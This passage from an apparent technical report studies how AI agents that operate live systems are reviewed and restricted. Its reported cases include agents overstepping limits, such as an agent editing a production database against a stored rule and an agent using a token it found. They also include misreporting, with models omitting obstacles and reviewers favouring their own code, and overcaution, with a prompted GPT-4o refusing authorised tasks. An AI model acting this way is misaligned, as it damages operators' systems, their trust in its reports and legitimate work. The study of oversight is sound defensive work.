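| The agent itself | Those that contradict, or have no support in, what the agent has already read | Its own reading of the request, errors in the records it read, and anything it never looked up |
| A second model that sees the proposal | Also some forgotten rules and misread requests | Anything missing from the material it receives, or wrong in it |
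| A reviewer that gathers its own evidence | Also those that a fresh look at the system would refute | Misreadings common to both models, errors in records that both consult, and premises that neither thinks of |

### Auditing the reasoning before acting

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, describe a method called SAVER for an agent that audits itself. It works in five steps:

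1. The model answers a question four times under different instructions. One version might start from assumptions and another from evidence.
2. The program scores the four chains of reasoning and picks two that are good but unlike each other.
3. The model audits both chains step by step against the question, the earlier steps and the evidence at hand, such as retrieved documents and tool outputs. It flags missing assumptions, unmet preconditions, unjustified inferences, circular reasoning, contradictions and overgeneralisations. For each flag it records where the problem is and what would count as fixing it.
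4. The model rewrites only the flagged parts and audits the chain again, for up to ten rounds.
5. The agent acts on the better of the two repaired chains.

The second step is there because several answers from one model often rest on the same hidden assumption, so their agreement proves little. If *q* is a chain's quality score and κ is the similarity between two chains, scaled so that identical chains score 1, the chance of picking chains *i* and *j* is proportional to

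exp(2β(*q*ᵢ + *q*ⱼ)) × (1 − κᵢⱼ²)

where β sets how much quality counts. Two nearly identical chains have a κ close to 1, so the program almost never picks them together, however good they are.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on question answering with three small models. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents:

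| Method | Correct answers | Violations per answer | Answers without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 34.8% | 2.65 | 7.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 38.3% | 1.98 | 24.9% |
| Debate among several agents | 43.1% | 1.33 | 36.7% |
| SAVER | 43.7% | 0.37 | 81.4% |
| SAVER without the audit | 43.8% | 1.37 | 42.7% |
| SAVER without the repair | 44.0% | 1.56 | 33.7% |

SAVER also beat Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, by about 3 points (43.7 versus 40.8 percent). But the last two rows suggest that the audit did not contribute to SAVER's accuracy, which was just as high without it. The audit did reduce the number of violations, but Yuan and colleagues counted those with the same audit procedure that SAVER had already used to revise its reasoning, so a low count was close to guaranteed.

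SAVER looks for unsupported steps but does not test premises against the world. In one case, a model estimated an arena's capacity at 3,700 seats. The audit flagged the guess, and the repair replaced it with the exact figure from a retrieved document. That is an improvement, but if the document had been out of date, the wrong figure would have passed the audit.

For the replica, such an audit would probably flag the leap from "no connections" to "unused". The agent could then pass the audit by writing down the assumption that no backup uses the server, without opening the backup log. This would still help a person reading the result, who could now see the assumption. But the old wiki page that calls the server a replica would count as evidence.

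### A second model before each write

*No Action Without a NOD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes NOD, a customer service system in which a separate reviewer checks any action that would change something. The system has three roles. The Navigator keeps a written record of the task, including what the customer wants, which constraints apply and what information is missing. The Operator talks to the customer and proposes actions. The Director reviews each write, such as cancelling an order or changing a booking, before it runs, and either passes it, sends it back for revision or aborts it, while reads run without review.

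The researchers tested NOD in a simulated shop and a simulated airline. In the self-review baseline, one model proposed each action and then checked it against the conversation. In the full system, smaller open-weight models did the routine work and GPT-5.1 was the Director. The table averages the results for four Qwen3 models. "Correct writes" is the share of executed writes that were correct.

| Arrangement | Shop: correct writes | Shop: tasks completed | Airline: correct writes | Airline: tasks completed |
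|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 77.4% | 41.2% | 82.0% | 35.2% |
| Agent reviews itself | 78.4% | 38.9% | 84.2% | 39.3% |
| Written record, no Director | 78.1% | 50.0% | 82.5% | 39.3% |
| Written record, same model as Director | 78.8% | 48.8% | 88.2% | 39.8% |
| Written record, GPT-5.1 as Director | 87.4% | 53.4% | 91.5% | 43.7% |

NOD clearly beat self-review, but it added both a written record and a stronger model. In the shop, the record alone accounted for most of the extra completed tasks, and a Director running on the same model as the agent added almost nothing. In the airline, though, the same-model Director raised the share of correct writes by nearly 6 points. A team that has only one model would do well to start with the written record.

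Access to a stronger model was not enough by itself to improve results. In another variant, GPT-5.1 rebuilt the written record at the moments when a Director would have reviewed the plan, but never told the agent that anything was wrong. Agents completed 39.2 percent of the airline tasks, about the same as with no Director. When GPT-5.1 could send a plan back for revision, they completed 46.5 percent.

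The Director was best at catching broken rules. Failures due to policy violations fell from 20.6 to 9.2 percent of runs in the shop and from 31.7 to 10.5 percent in the airline. But a stricter reviewer can reduce the number of tasks completed. Yang and colleagues compared their most lenient instructions with ones that told the Director to block any write that lacked clear support. In the shop, the stricter instructions raised the share of correct writes from 83.4 to 87.7 percent but lowered completed tasks from 50.9 to 45.3 percent.

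The Director has no tools, so it judges only from the conversation, the written record and the rules. It can detect that the agent forgot a customer's price limit. But in the earlier reservation experiments, a search returned one of two matching bookings with no sign of the other, so a Director would also have seen only one.

### When the reviewer can run its own tests

Evidence from programming suggests that giving a reviewer tools may not solve this. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten current models 280 chains of 20 programming requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request began in a new conversation, and the agent worked on whatever code it had left after the previous request. Hidden tests based on the developers' own tests checked every result, but the agent never learned the outcome.

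The models completed about 95 percent of single requests that started from the developers' code, but only 51 percent of the chains. Each new request in a chain relied on the premise that the existing code worked. When an earlier mistake had made that premise false, the next request failed about twice as often, partly because difficult requests came in clusters. Even so, the same requests failed 9 to 19 points less often when the agent started from the developers' code. Earlier agent code that had passed the hidden tests was nearly as good a starting point as the developers' code, with a gap of at most 3.6 points for any model.

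Cuadron and Gupta then asked whether a reviewer could catch the mistakes. They paired wrong implementations with correct ones of the same request by the same model, and had each of the ten models review them all without being told who wrote them. Reviewers could write and run tests. Overall they were right 53 percent of the time, and these five are typical:

| Reviewer | Accepted wrong code | Rejected correct code | Judged both versions correctly |
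|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

Random guessing would get both versions right in 25 percent of pairs. The Claude models and Kimi K3 approved nearly everything, while the GPT models rejected a lot of correct code along with the wrong code.

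The three GPT models were also much more lenient with their own code, but no more accurate. They accepted 68 to 82 percent of their own wrong implementations but only 37 to 52 percent of other models', and they also rejected less of their own correct code. They hadn't been told which code was theirs, so one plausible explanation is that a model judges code by its own reading of the request, which its own code naturally fits.

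The reviewers' tests seem to have had the same weakness. Nearly every reviewer ran tests, but for most models the tests distinguished the wrong version from the correct one in fewer than 9 percent of pairs. In a related experiment, four models wrote tests from the specification alone, and the developers' correct code passed only 30 to 56 percent of these test suites. Writing a test requires deciding what the right result is, so a reviewer that misreads the request will write a test for the wrong result.

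The 53 percent figure is probably too pessimistic for ordinary reviews. The agent that wrote each wrong implementation had already missed its mistakes, so the reviewers saw mainly the harder ones. Some specifications may also have been unclear, and a reviewer can't catch a departure from a requirement that the specification leaves out. A model had written the specifications from the hidden tests, and when two models tried them working from the developers' code, about one in five were never solved by either model.

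A reviewer of changes to a live system often has an easier question to answer. A PostgreSQL query can check whether a server is a standby, and it returns true or false regardless of how the reviewer reads the request. In the earlier study by Wang and colleagues, an agent found thousands of false claims by checking claims one at a time. So it seems better to give a reviewer one premise at a time, with the means to look it up, than to ask whether a whole plan is right. None of these studies has tested that on a running system, and the reviewer would still have to think to check the backup log. For dangers a team already knows about, a fixed check of the command, covered in a later section, doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

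### What a message from outside is worth

An agent that can't find its own mistakes can still repair some of them once told they exist. When Cuadron and Gupta sent the agent a "verification failed" message after each failed request and allowed one repair attempt, the share of completed chains rose from 51 to 59 percent. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points depending on the model. Agents repaired 28 to 60 percent of newly failing tests by the next request with the message, compared with 8 to 30 percent without it. A fresh start on the same code without the message didn't help.

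Repeating a bare rejection raised the share of mistakes that GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 repaired from about 30 percent after one round to between 54 and 59 percent after eight. Naming the failing tests once achieved about as much as three rounds of bare rejection. The agent had been working from a false premise about its code, and the name of a failing test gave it a fact that contradicted that premise.

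Infrequent false alarms did little harm. Randomly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 points, although rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit. The repairs also caused some damage, as the share of chains in which the agent broke a previously passing test rose by 3 to 9 points.

The hidden tests supplied these messages, and a team running a live system has no equivalent. A person who opens the new page and sees that it doesn't load can report the problem instead, but that only works if the team can still correct the change. If the agent has deleted the only copy of a database, a report afterward is too late, so a read before the write has to reveal the problem.

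### What to show the reviewer

A reviewer that sees only the agent's account can't tell whether the agent checked a premise or assumed it. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents the Goal-Plan-Action framework, in which several language models act as judges and read the full log after a run. Each checks for one kind of failure, such as a poor plan or a misused tool.

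One of these judges checks logical consistency. It tries to trace every claim to something earlier in the log, flags implicit assumptions, and cites the numbered entry where each problem occurs. In an example from its instructions, an agent planned to look up a statistic about women in computer science with its search tool, but then wrote that it recalled the statistic and used it to give 30 years as its final answer. The log contained no tool call matching that plan, so the example labels the statistic as unverified. Another judge checks whether the agent reported its tools' output accurately.

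On 59 test logs from a research agent, the judges together found 267 of the 281 errors that people had labelled, or 95 percent. The best version of a single all-purpose judge found 55 percent. All the judges ran on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. About a quarter of the logical-consistency judge's findings did not match the human labels for that category, although Jia and colleagues noticed that some unmatched findings were real errors the annotators had missed.

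These results look much better than the 53 percent in the code reviews, but the tasks are different. Checking whether an agent ran a search mostly means reading the log, and a matching entry doesn't show that it was the right search. Still, this kind of review would separate observed premises from assumed ones, which the audit needs. For the replica, it would accept "no program has connected for 30 days", because the agent queried the connection log, and flag "no backup depends on this server", because no tool call supports it.

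The log also helps reviewers catch problems that agents leave out of their reports. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that, in two tests, these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A reviewer who read only the final message would not know that the file was missing, but a log of the tool calls should contain the failed attempt to open it.

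Summaries carry a similar risk: as Hu (2026) found in *Silence Is Endorsement*, a summary can lose the fact that a claim was never verified, and reviewers then approve more actions. Hu recommends storing each claim's status as structured data that stays attached to the claim. For the replica, the reviewer might receive this:

| Claim | Raw observation | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program has connected for 30 days | The query and its complete output | Connection log, read today | Checked |
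| The server is a replica | None | Wiki page, date unknown | Not checked |
| No backup depends on it | None | None | Not checked |

The harness should fill in the observations from its own log of tool calls. If the agent fills them in, it can mark a premise as checked without having run the read.

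## What can read-only diagnosis establish, and how well do agents do it?

Read-only diagnosis works by elimination. Several causes could explain the same symptom, but each would affect the rest of the system differently, so a read that contradicts the effects expected from one cause rules it out. This method finds the true cause only if someone has included it among the candidates.

### Payments fail after a deployment

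Suppose a shop deploys a new version of its software at 14:00, and payments start failing minutes later. The payment service calls an order service, which writes each order to a database. Everything runs on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs in units called *pods* and uses labels to find each service's pods.

An agent considers three causes. The new settings may give the order service the wrong port for the database. The database may have become read-only, so it rejects every new order. Or the deployment may have changed a label, so Kubernetes no longer finds the order service's pods.

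| Read | Wrong port | Read-only database | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the payment service depends on | Order service, then database | The same | The same |
| Pods listed behind the order service | Some | Some | None |
| The order service's error log | Refused connections | Rejected writes | Nothing new since 14:00 |
| The port in the settings and the port the database uses | Different | The same | The same |
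| The database's read-only setting | Off | On | Off |

The dependency query doesn't distinguish between the possible causes, but it gives the agent a reason to look beyond the payment service, whose own log shows only that its calls fail. If Kubernetes lists any pods behind the order service, the agent can rule out a wrong label as the cause.

The agent can then use the error log to tell the listed causes apart, because each would produce a different result. But refused connections would also fit a crashed database, which wasn't on the list, so the agent has to compare the two ports before it can blame the settings.

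An impatient engineer might restart the order service first. That would fix none of the three causes, and replacing the pods would delete their local logs unless another system had already collected them. A restart that works can be worse for the diagnosis. If the new version had been opening database connections without closing them, a restart would close them all, and payments would resume until the connections ran out again. The restart would also erase the list of open connections showing which program held them. Copying the logs and that list before restarting usually takes very little time.

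### How well agents diagnose recorded faults

All three causes are among the 57 fault types that Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used to test agents in *Cloud-OpsBench*. They injected faults into a real Kubernetes cluster running either OnlineBoutique, a sample shop with 11 services, or TrainTicket, a sample booking system with 41. They planned 800 faults and kept the 754 that produced stable symptoms.

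The researchers ran twelve diagnostic tools against each broken system and stored the outputs, about 600 per fault for OnlineBoutique and 1,700 for TrainTicket. An agent can later call the tools in any order and receive the recorded outputs. Every agent therefore investigates the same fault, and none can change anything.

The agent starts with a description of the symptom and has up to 20 steps to name both the faulty component and the type of fault. On average, eleven models got both right in 59 percent of OnlineBoutique cases and 49 percent of TrainTicket cases. The best scores were 78 percent for GLM-5.1 on OnlineBoutique and 68 percent for GPT-5 on TrainTicket.

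Agents could often find the faulty component without working out what was wrong with it. On OnlineBoutique, GPT-5 named the right component in 86 percent of cases but the right fault type in only 69 percent. On TrainTicket, some agents made the opposite mistake. They recognised a database fault from an error in a service's log, then blamed that service instead of the database.

GPT-5 solved nearly 90 percent of TrainTicket's easy and medium faults but none of the hard ones. The hard faults were injected slowdowns, during which the pods can look healthy and the cause does not appear in the logs.

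### Evidence graphs

An agent can also guess the right answer. For each fault, annotators therefore listed the facts an agent should have observed, called *milestones*, and joined them in a logical formula. In one case, a currency service received no requests because of a label mismatch, and the formula was

M₁ ∧ [M₄ ∨ (M₂ ∧ M₃)]

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". M₁ is the observation that no pods are listed behind the service. M₂ is the set of labels the service looks for, and M₃ is the set its pods actually carry. M₄ is the application's configuration file, which shows both. The agent can use any tool that reveals these facts, and extra reads don't lower this score.

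The evidence is complete when the formula is true. For partial credit, an "and" takes the average of its parts and an "or" takes the best one. An agent that observed M₁ and M₂ but never looked at the pods' labels would score

[1 + max(0, (1 + 0)/2)] / 2 = 0.75

Its evidence would be incomplete even if it correctly reported a mismatch.

GPT-5 named the right cause with incomplete evidence in 33.1 percent of OnlineBoutique cases and 29.4 percent of TrainTicket cases. These cases made up nearly half of its correct diagnoses.

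The annotators might have overlooked other valid ways of reaching the answer, so Wang, Yu and colleagues checked 100 such runs from three models by hand. In 73, the agent found a revealing log entry or event but didn't trace it back to the faulty setting or resource. In 22, the evidence was still consistent with other causes. Only five runs had reached the answer by a valid route that was missing from the graph.

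One TrainTicket run had a fault much like the wrong-port cause above. A login service's settings pointed to port 34001 on the database, which used port 3306. The agent saw refused connections, confirmed that it could not reach the address, and correctly reported a wrong port, but it never looked up the right one.

### Does a right answer with incomplete evidence justify a write?

Before a write, nobody knows whether the agent's answer is right. A reviewer can see only the answer and its evidence, so it matters how often answers with incomplete evidence turn out to be correct. The published Cloud-OpsBench figures allow a calculation:

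| Model and application | Correct when the evidence was complete | Correct when it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OnlineBoutique | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-5, TrainTicket | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, OnlineBoutique | 88% | 44% |
| Qwen3-14B, OnlineBoutique | 60% | 20% |

Some of the gap is probably because simple faults are easier both to diagnose and to document. Even so, when GPT-5's evidence was incomplete, its diagnosis was wrong about half the time, which is far too often for an irreversible change. Complete evidence doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis either. When Qwen3-14B collected everything it needed, it still drew the wrong conclusion 40 percent of the time.

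An agent may identify the right cause and still lack a fact it needs for the repair. In the TrainTicket run, the agent knew that port 34001 was wrong but had not read what the correct port was. It might have guessed 3306, the usual port for that kind of database, and been right this time.

The evidence needed also depends on the change. Rolling back the shop's deployment would fix either the wrong port or the wrong label, so the team wouldn't have to find out first which one was the cause. The rollback wouldn't help if the database was read-only for some unrelated reason, but the team could normally reverse it. It seems reasonable to accept incomplete evidence for a reversible change that would help with most of the remaining possible causes. Deleting data to free space on a full disk would require much more evidence.

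Live systems don't come with evidence graphs, so the team has to decide which facts a diagnosis requires, much as it lists essential premises in an audit. A later section covers benchmarks in which agents also repair the faults they find.

### Newer models

GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models are better at finding the faulty component. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the logs, measurements and call records for 90 faults from eight public datasets. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both running in Codex, ranked the right component first in about 87 percent of cases. With a simpler harness that let it query the data, GPT-6.1 Sol took 45 seconds per case and was right in about 86 percent. A diagnosis that fast would add little delay even during an outage. But the test didn't score the type of fault or the evidence, so the agents may have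 been guessing in some of these cases too.

In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) did score the evidence. They injected faults into data pipelines, which turn raw records into reports. In one case, a revenue figure was $124 million instead of $127 million because an earlier stage was using the previous day's exchange rates, and nothing raised an error.

GPT-5.6 Sol found the root cause in 69 percent of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 63 percent. Sol had inspected less than half of the expected evidence in 15 percent of its correct runs, and Sonnet 5 in 17 percent. Both shares are lower than GPT-5's in Cloud-OpsBench, but the standard here is much looser, so the difference doesn't show that newer models investigate more thoroughly.

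Across seven models, agents gave a correct diagnosis without inspecting enough evidence 75 times, all in cases where the system had raised an explicit error. In the 105 correct diagnoses where a number was wrong but the system raised no error, the agent had always inspected enough evidence. An error message often seems to let an agent name the cause without tracing it, which fits the Cloud-OpsBench runs that stopped at a log entry.

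Making agents collect evidence can also improve their answers. When Kwok and colleagues trained a small model with a reward for inspecting the right evidence, its accuracy rose from 29 to 37 percent. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,000 runs and traced the wrong diagnoses to evidence that agents left out or misread and to unsupported reasoning. They built two safeguards, one to ground the diagnosis in evidence and one to verify it. Accuracy rose in every configuration they tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points.

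### Sixteen ways to reason badly

Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, examined reasoning separately from data handling by supplying ready-made alerts and a map of the system's components. They ran 48,000 fault scenarios on six open-weight models, using 228 days of computing time. In some runs, the agent explored the map with tools. In others, the model received everything at once and had to give a diagnosis in a single pass.

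The task was still hard for these models. The best, Qwen 3 32B, named both the right component and the right fault type as its first answer in 31 percent of cases on one application and 3.5 percent on the other. The models often did no better when they explored with tools than when they answered in one pass.

From 170 sampled runs, the researchers drew up a list of 16 reasoning failures. GPT-5 then looked for these failures in 3,073 runs, and a check of 30 by two of the researchers showed high agreement. These four were most clearly linked to wrong diagnoses:

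| Failure | How it might look in the payment example |
|---|---|
| Anchoring on one hypothesis too early | Blaming the deployment because it came first and never checking the database |
| Repeating work without progress | Reading the payment service's log again and again |
| Choosing evidence arbitrarily | Following one of many alerts for no particular reason |
| Keeping a belief that the evidence has contradicted | Still blaming the label after seeing pods listed behind the service |

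The share of correct diagnoses was at least 15 percentage points lower when one of these failures was present. The failures may not have caused the wrong answers, since a difficult fault could lead to both. The models were small and are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. The list is still useful to a reviewer reading an agent's log, because all four failures leave signs there.

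Removing the alerts based on traces, which record calls between services, often improved the diagnoses. The traces were noisy, and models tended to follow the calls and ignore other connections, such as two services sharing a machine.

### Causes invented from a summary

In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested models that couldn't read the system. They collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, and removed any sentence that gave away the cause. Each model received only an incident's title and a short summary, and had to state the root cause.

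The researchers checked by hand 375 answers from three models (GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1) on 125 incidents. Only 99 answers (26.4 percent) were correct, and just seven of those matched the real cause precisely. Of the 276 wrong answers, the researchers classified 84 as hallucinations, which contained invented facts, and 73 as reasoning errors. The models declined to answer for lack of evidence in only 16.

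In one incident, Google's customers couldn't attach files to support requests. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes incoming traffic among servers. Working from a summary of the incident, the model diagnosed a likely problem with "the backend service, API, or database handling file uploads". Nothing in the summary pointed to the load balancer, so a careful engineer would also have had to guess. The sensible answer was to ask for the recent configuration changes.

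These models are older than today's best, and a newer one might decline more often. But no model could reliably identify a cause that the summary doesn't contain, so a team that pastes an incident summary into a chatbot should treat the reply as a list of things to check.

Agents that can read the system may also report a problem that doesn't exist. *Causely* (2026), a study that favours the commercial diagnosis product of the same name, asked agents whether anything was wrong with a healthy system. Without the product, they used 1.4 to 7.2 times as much time and computation as on a real fault, and kept looking until they found some pattern to report as an incident. The list of candidate causes should therefore include "nothing is wrong", along with the reads that would support it.

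### What reading cannot settle

Sometimes two causes predict the same result for every available read. Suppose payments had become slow at 14:00, when the shop deployed its new version and also began a sale that doubled its traffic. Every graph would fit either explanation, but the team could send 1 percent of payments to a server still running the old version. If that server was fast under the same traffic, the new version would be the likely cause. This test is a write because it changes where requests go, though it is small and the team can stop it at any time. It affects real customers' payments, so somebody should approve it first.

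The evidence can also be missing. In one case Bi and colleagues studied, a shop's inventory service had no pods behind it, the same kind of fault as the wrong label. The inventory service logged no errors because no requests reached it. Its traffic fell from about 1,450 requests a minute to none, while the shopping-cart service logged refused connections. One agent followed a fixed procedure, never read the logs, and blamed the cart. Another traced the chain of calls but compared only the calls each service received, and it stopped at the cart too. Agents that could choose their own reads found the refused connections and named the inventory service.

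Agents can misinterpret accurate results. Some agents in Cloud-OpsBench tested a connection on the wrong port and took the resulting failure for a symptom of the fault. Others saw an empty list of pods and treated it as a lack of evidence, when it was the most important clue.

Even read-only queries can slow a live system. A query that scans every row of a large orders table uses the same disks and processors that serve customers, and during an outage it could make a slow service fail completely. An agent can reduce this risk by setting a time limit, asking for fewer rows, or querying a replica, although a replica may be slightly out of date.

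Reads can also expose secrets. Configuration files and environment settings often contain passwords, and once an agent prints them, they enter its context, its logs and possibly the systems of the company that runs the model. This disclosure can't be undone, even though the read changes nothing in the system. A read can also give the agent new powers, as happened at PocketOS when the agent found a token in an unrelated file.

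Finally, some commands that look like reads are writes. In PostgreSQL, putting `EXPLAIN` in front of a statement shows how the database would carry it out, without running it. `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` runs the statement so that it can report the actual timings. For example, an engineer who wants to know why a deletion is slow might type

`EXPLAIN ANALYZE DELETE FROM orders WHERE created_at < '2020-01-01';`

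and the database would delete the orders. Leaving out `ANALYZE` avoids this but gives only estimates. Running the command inside a transaction and then rolling it back restores the rows, but until the rollback the deletion holds locks that can block other changes to the same orders.

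## How is an agent kept to reading until a change is approved?

A team can instruct an agent not to write to a live system, or it can give the agent read-only credentials. An instruction works only if the model follows it. The agent in Meiklejohn's project had a stored rule against editing the production database by hand and edited it anyway. With read-only credentials, the database rejects the agent's writes even if the model decides to make them.

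### Instructions and enforcement

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian compared an instruction with a block in 144 simulated tasks from personnel administration and server operations. In 120 of them, the agent was supposed to stop because it lacked a required detail, couldn't confirm the state of the system, or had no authorisation. In the other 24, the user had supplied everything and the agent was supposed to go ahead.

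They ran seven models with no safety policy, with a prompt telling them when to pause, and with a *checkpoint*, a program between the agent and its tools. The checkpoint confirmed that every required field was present and polled the system's state. It also asked a separate model, GPT-4o, whether the user had authorised the action. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Stopped when it should: no policy / prompt / checkpoint | Acted when it should: no policy / prompt / checkpoint |
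|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 83% / 90% | 79% / 4% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 78% / 90% | 71% / 79% / 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 76% / 90% | 29% / 8% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 82% / 91% | 46% / 63% / 92% |

The prompt made every model stop more often, but with it, GPT-4o refused 23 of the 24 tasks the user had authorised. The checkpoint stopped more hazardous actions than the prompt for all seven models. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian suggest that in the remaining tenth of hazardous tasks, the agent declined without calling a tool, so the checkpoint had nothing to block. Only the small Llama model completed fewer authorised tasks with the checkpoint than with no policy. With 24 authorised tasks, each one changes the completion rate by about 4 percentage points. Newer models may also follow the prompt better.

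The checkpoint tests whether a required detail is present, which is easier than testing whether a premise is true. If a user asked an agent to delete the replica `orders-db-2`, the request would name a real server and have the user's authorisation, so the checkpoint would let it through unless somebody had already configured it to look up where the backups come from.

### Taking away the ability to write

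The simplest arrangement uses two credentials. The agent investigates with one that can only read, and the harness keeps the other and uses it after a change is approved. This fails if the agent can reach a broader credential, like the token at PocketOS. The standard "view" role in Kubernetes leaves out Secrets, the objects that store passwords and keys, to keep them away from read-only accounts.

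A database can enforce the same limit through its own accounts. In PostgreSQL, an administrator can create a role that may read tables but not insert, update or delete rows. But some functions run with their owner's permissions, so a query that calls one may still change data. Setting a session to read-only by default is much weaker, because the agent can turn the setting off with one command. A database role also can't stop an agent from deleting the server's disk through the cloud provider.

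A harness can also withhold the shell and offer only tools that run queries. The protection then depends on how each tool is restricted. In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a model-based judge that inspects a computer after a task. They gave it a shell with a list of forbidden commands and opened databases in read-only mode. Read-only mode is safer because it blocks every write to the data, whereas the list blocks only the commands on it.

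Write access can also expire after one named change. AWS does this for its operations agent, as Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, describes. The customer creates a role that sets the most the agent could ever do. When an operator approves a change, AWS issues temporary credentials with a second policy that covers only that operation and those resources. The agent can then do only what both allow:

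allowed actions = role's permissions ∩ approved operation

where ∩ means "in both". AWS also keeps a list of supported operations. In Takayama's test, the agent added a missing network route after approval but couldn't restore a firewall rule, because that operation wasn't on the list. The role itself would have allowed it.

Microsoft's equivalent, Azure SRE Agent, has a looser form of this. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, an agent without write access can temporarily use an administrator's permissions for an operation, then return to its own identity. Microsoft describes a time limit on this access, while AWS also restricts what the credentials can do.

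An expiring grant blocks every change except the one the operator approved, so if the operator approves switching off the wrong server, the credentials will let the agent do it.

### The defaults at Microsoft, AWS and Google

| Agent | Access at the start | Approval for writes |
|---|---|---|
| Azure SRE Agent | Mostly read-only | Depends on the run mode and the permission level |
| AWS Ops Agent, formerly DevOps Agent | Read-only | An operator approves every change |
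| Google's AI Operator | No standing credentials | A person approves critical operations, while minor incidents need no approval |

Microsoft's *Run modes* lists two modes. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and waits for an administrator. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards. Microsoft's description of how the agent carries out fixes also mentions a ReadOnly mode for agents that only monitor.

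The agent's general setting defaults to Review, but it applies only to plans and tasks that have no mode of their own. New incident response plans and scheduled tasks start in Autonomous. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, so a team that follows this advice has to switch each new incident plan to Review.

The permission level gives stronger protection. A Reader agent must ask an administrator for temporary write access, even in Autonomous mode, whereas a Privileged agent in that mode can write without asking anyone. A Reader agent still isn't strictly read-only, because Microsoft always includes a role that can close alerts and change monitoring settings. The agent could therefore close an alert after wrongly concluding that the fault was over.

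In Review mode, the agent needs approval only for operations on Azure's infrastructure. It can send emails and post messages without approval unless the team adds other controls. Microsoft blocks the agent from running any command that deletes or removes a resource or reads the store of keys and passwords. A team can still lose data without a delete command. For example, an update that shortens how long a service keeps its backups may cause the service to discard the older ones.

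AWS made its agent generally available in March 2026 and added the ability to make changes on 25 August. To enable changes, a customer has to create the role described above and then turn on a separate setting. The ready-made permissions in AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) cover almost everything except identity and account services, so the agent is restricted mainly by the limits on each approved operation. The agent refuses to delete resources even if the role allows it and an operator approves. According to AWS's *ApprovalAction*, each approval can include the identifier of one paused tool call, which ties the approval to the request that the operator saw.

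Google separates the agent that diagnoses from the program that makes changes. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe how AI Operator investigates an alert and sends its proposed mitigation to a control system called Actus. Actus does a dry run, confirms that the change belongs to an open incident and checks for conflicting actions. If the risk seems high, Actus withdraws the agent's permission to act alone and sends the request to an engineer. Engineers can also use an emergency control to pause all agents' changes.

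These companies expect to need fewer approvals in future. According to Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said in December 2026 that approving agents' actions one by one limits their usefulness. AWS's new Greenlight service is meant to derive rules from a company's policies and past practice, and to enforce them outside the agent's environment. Such rules can block the kinds of action a company has forbidden, but a deletion that follows every rule may still be based on a false premise.

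### What a dry run proves

Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that any system Google's agents use must offer a dry run. In Terraform, the command is `terraform plan`. It reads the current resources, compares them with the written description, and lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy. For the replica, the list would end like this:

`Plan: 0 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.`

If the team saves this plan and applies the saved file, Terraform will attempt only the listed actions. At DataTalks.Club, the false premise was about what the command would affect, so such a preview would have exposed it. In the replica case, the false premise was that no backup depended on the replica. If somebody set up the backup job outside Terraform, the plan would not include it. The preview would be accurate, but an approver would see the same single server in the request and the plan, and could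 approve the change without learning about the backup.

Kubernetes has a similar preview:

`kubectl apply --dry-run=server -f settings.yaml`

The cluster checks the caller's permissions, fills in default values and applies its own rules, then discards the result. This shows that the cluster would accept the change at that moment, but not that the program would work afterwards, since nothing starts running. In the earlier payment example, settings with the wrong database port would pass because the wrong port is still a valid number. Replacing `server` with `client` skips the cluster's checks.

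A read-only agent can't run this preview itself, because Kubernetes requires the same permissions for a server-side dry run as for the real change. The harness has to run it and return the output. A Terraform plan mostly needs read access, but it can run outside programs named in the configuration. If an agent wrote that configuration, somebody should read it before anyone runs the plan with powerful credentials.

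### Checking the command or the screen

A program can also inspect each command before it runs. The checker in *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) looks for the program that the command calls, has the shell parse the command, and compares the command's options with the tool's help text. Althoubi tested it on 9,930 shell commands for 482 installed tools. One fifth were valid examples from a public collection. Althoubi gave each of the others an error, such as a nonexistent program, broken syntax or an option that the tool doesn't have.

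It caught 95.8 percent of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0 percent of the valid ones, usually in under 3 milliseconds. All the false alarms came from real options that it had failed to find in the help text. The other two checks caught half of the errors with no false alarms, so Althoubi recommends that those two block commands and the option check only give a warning.

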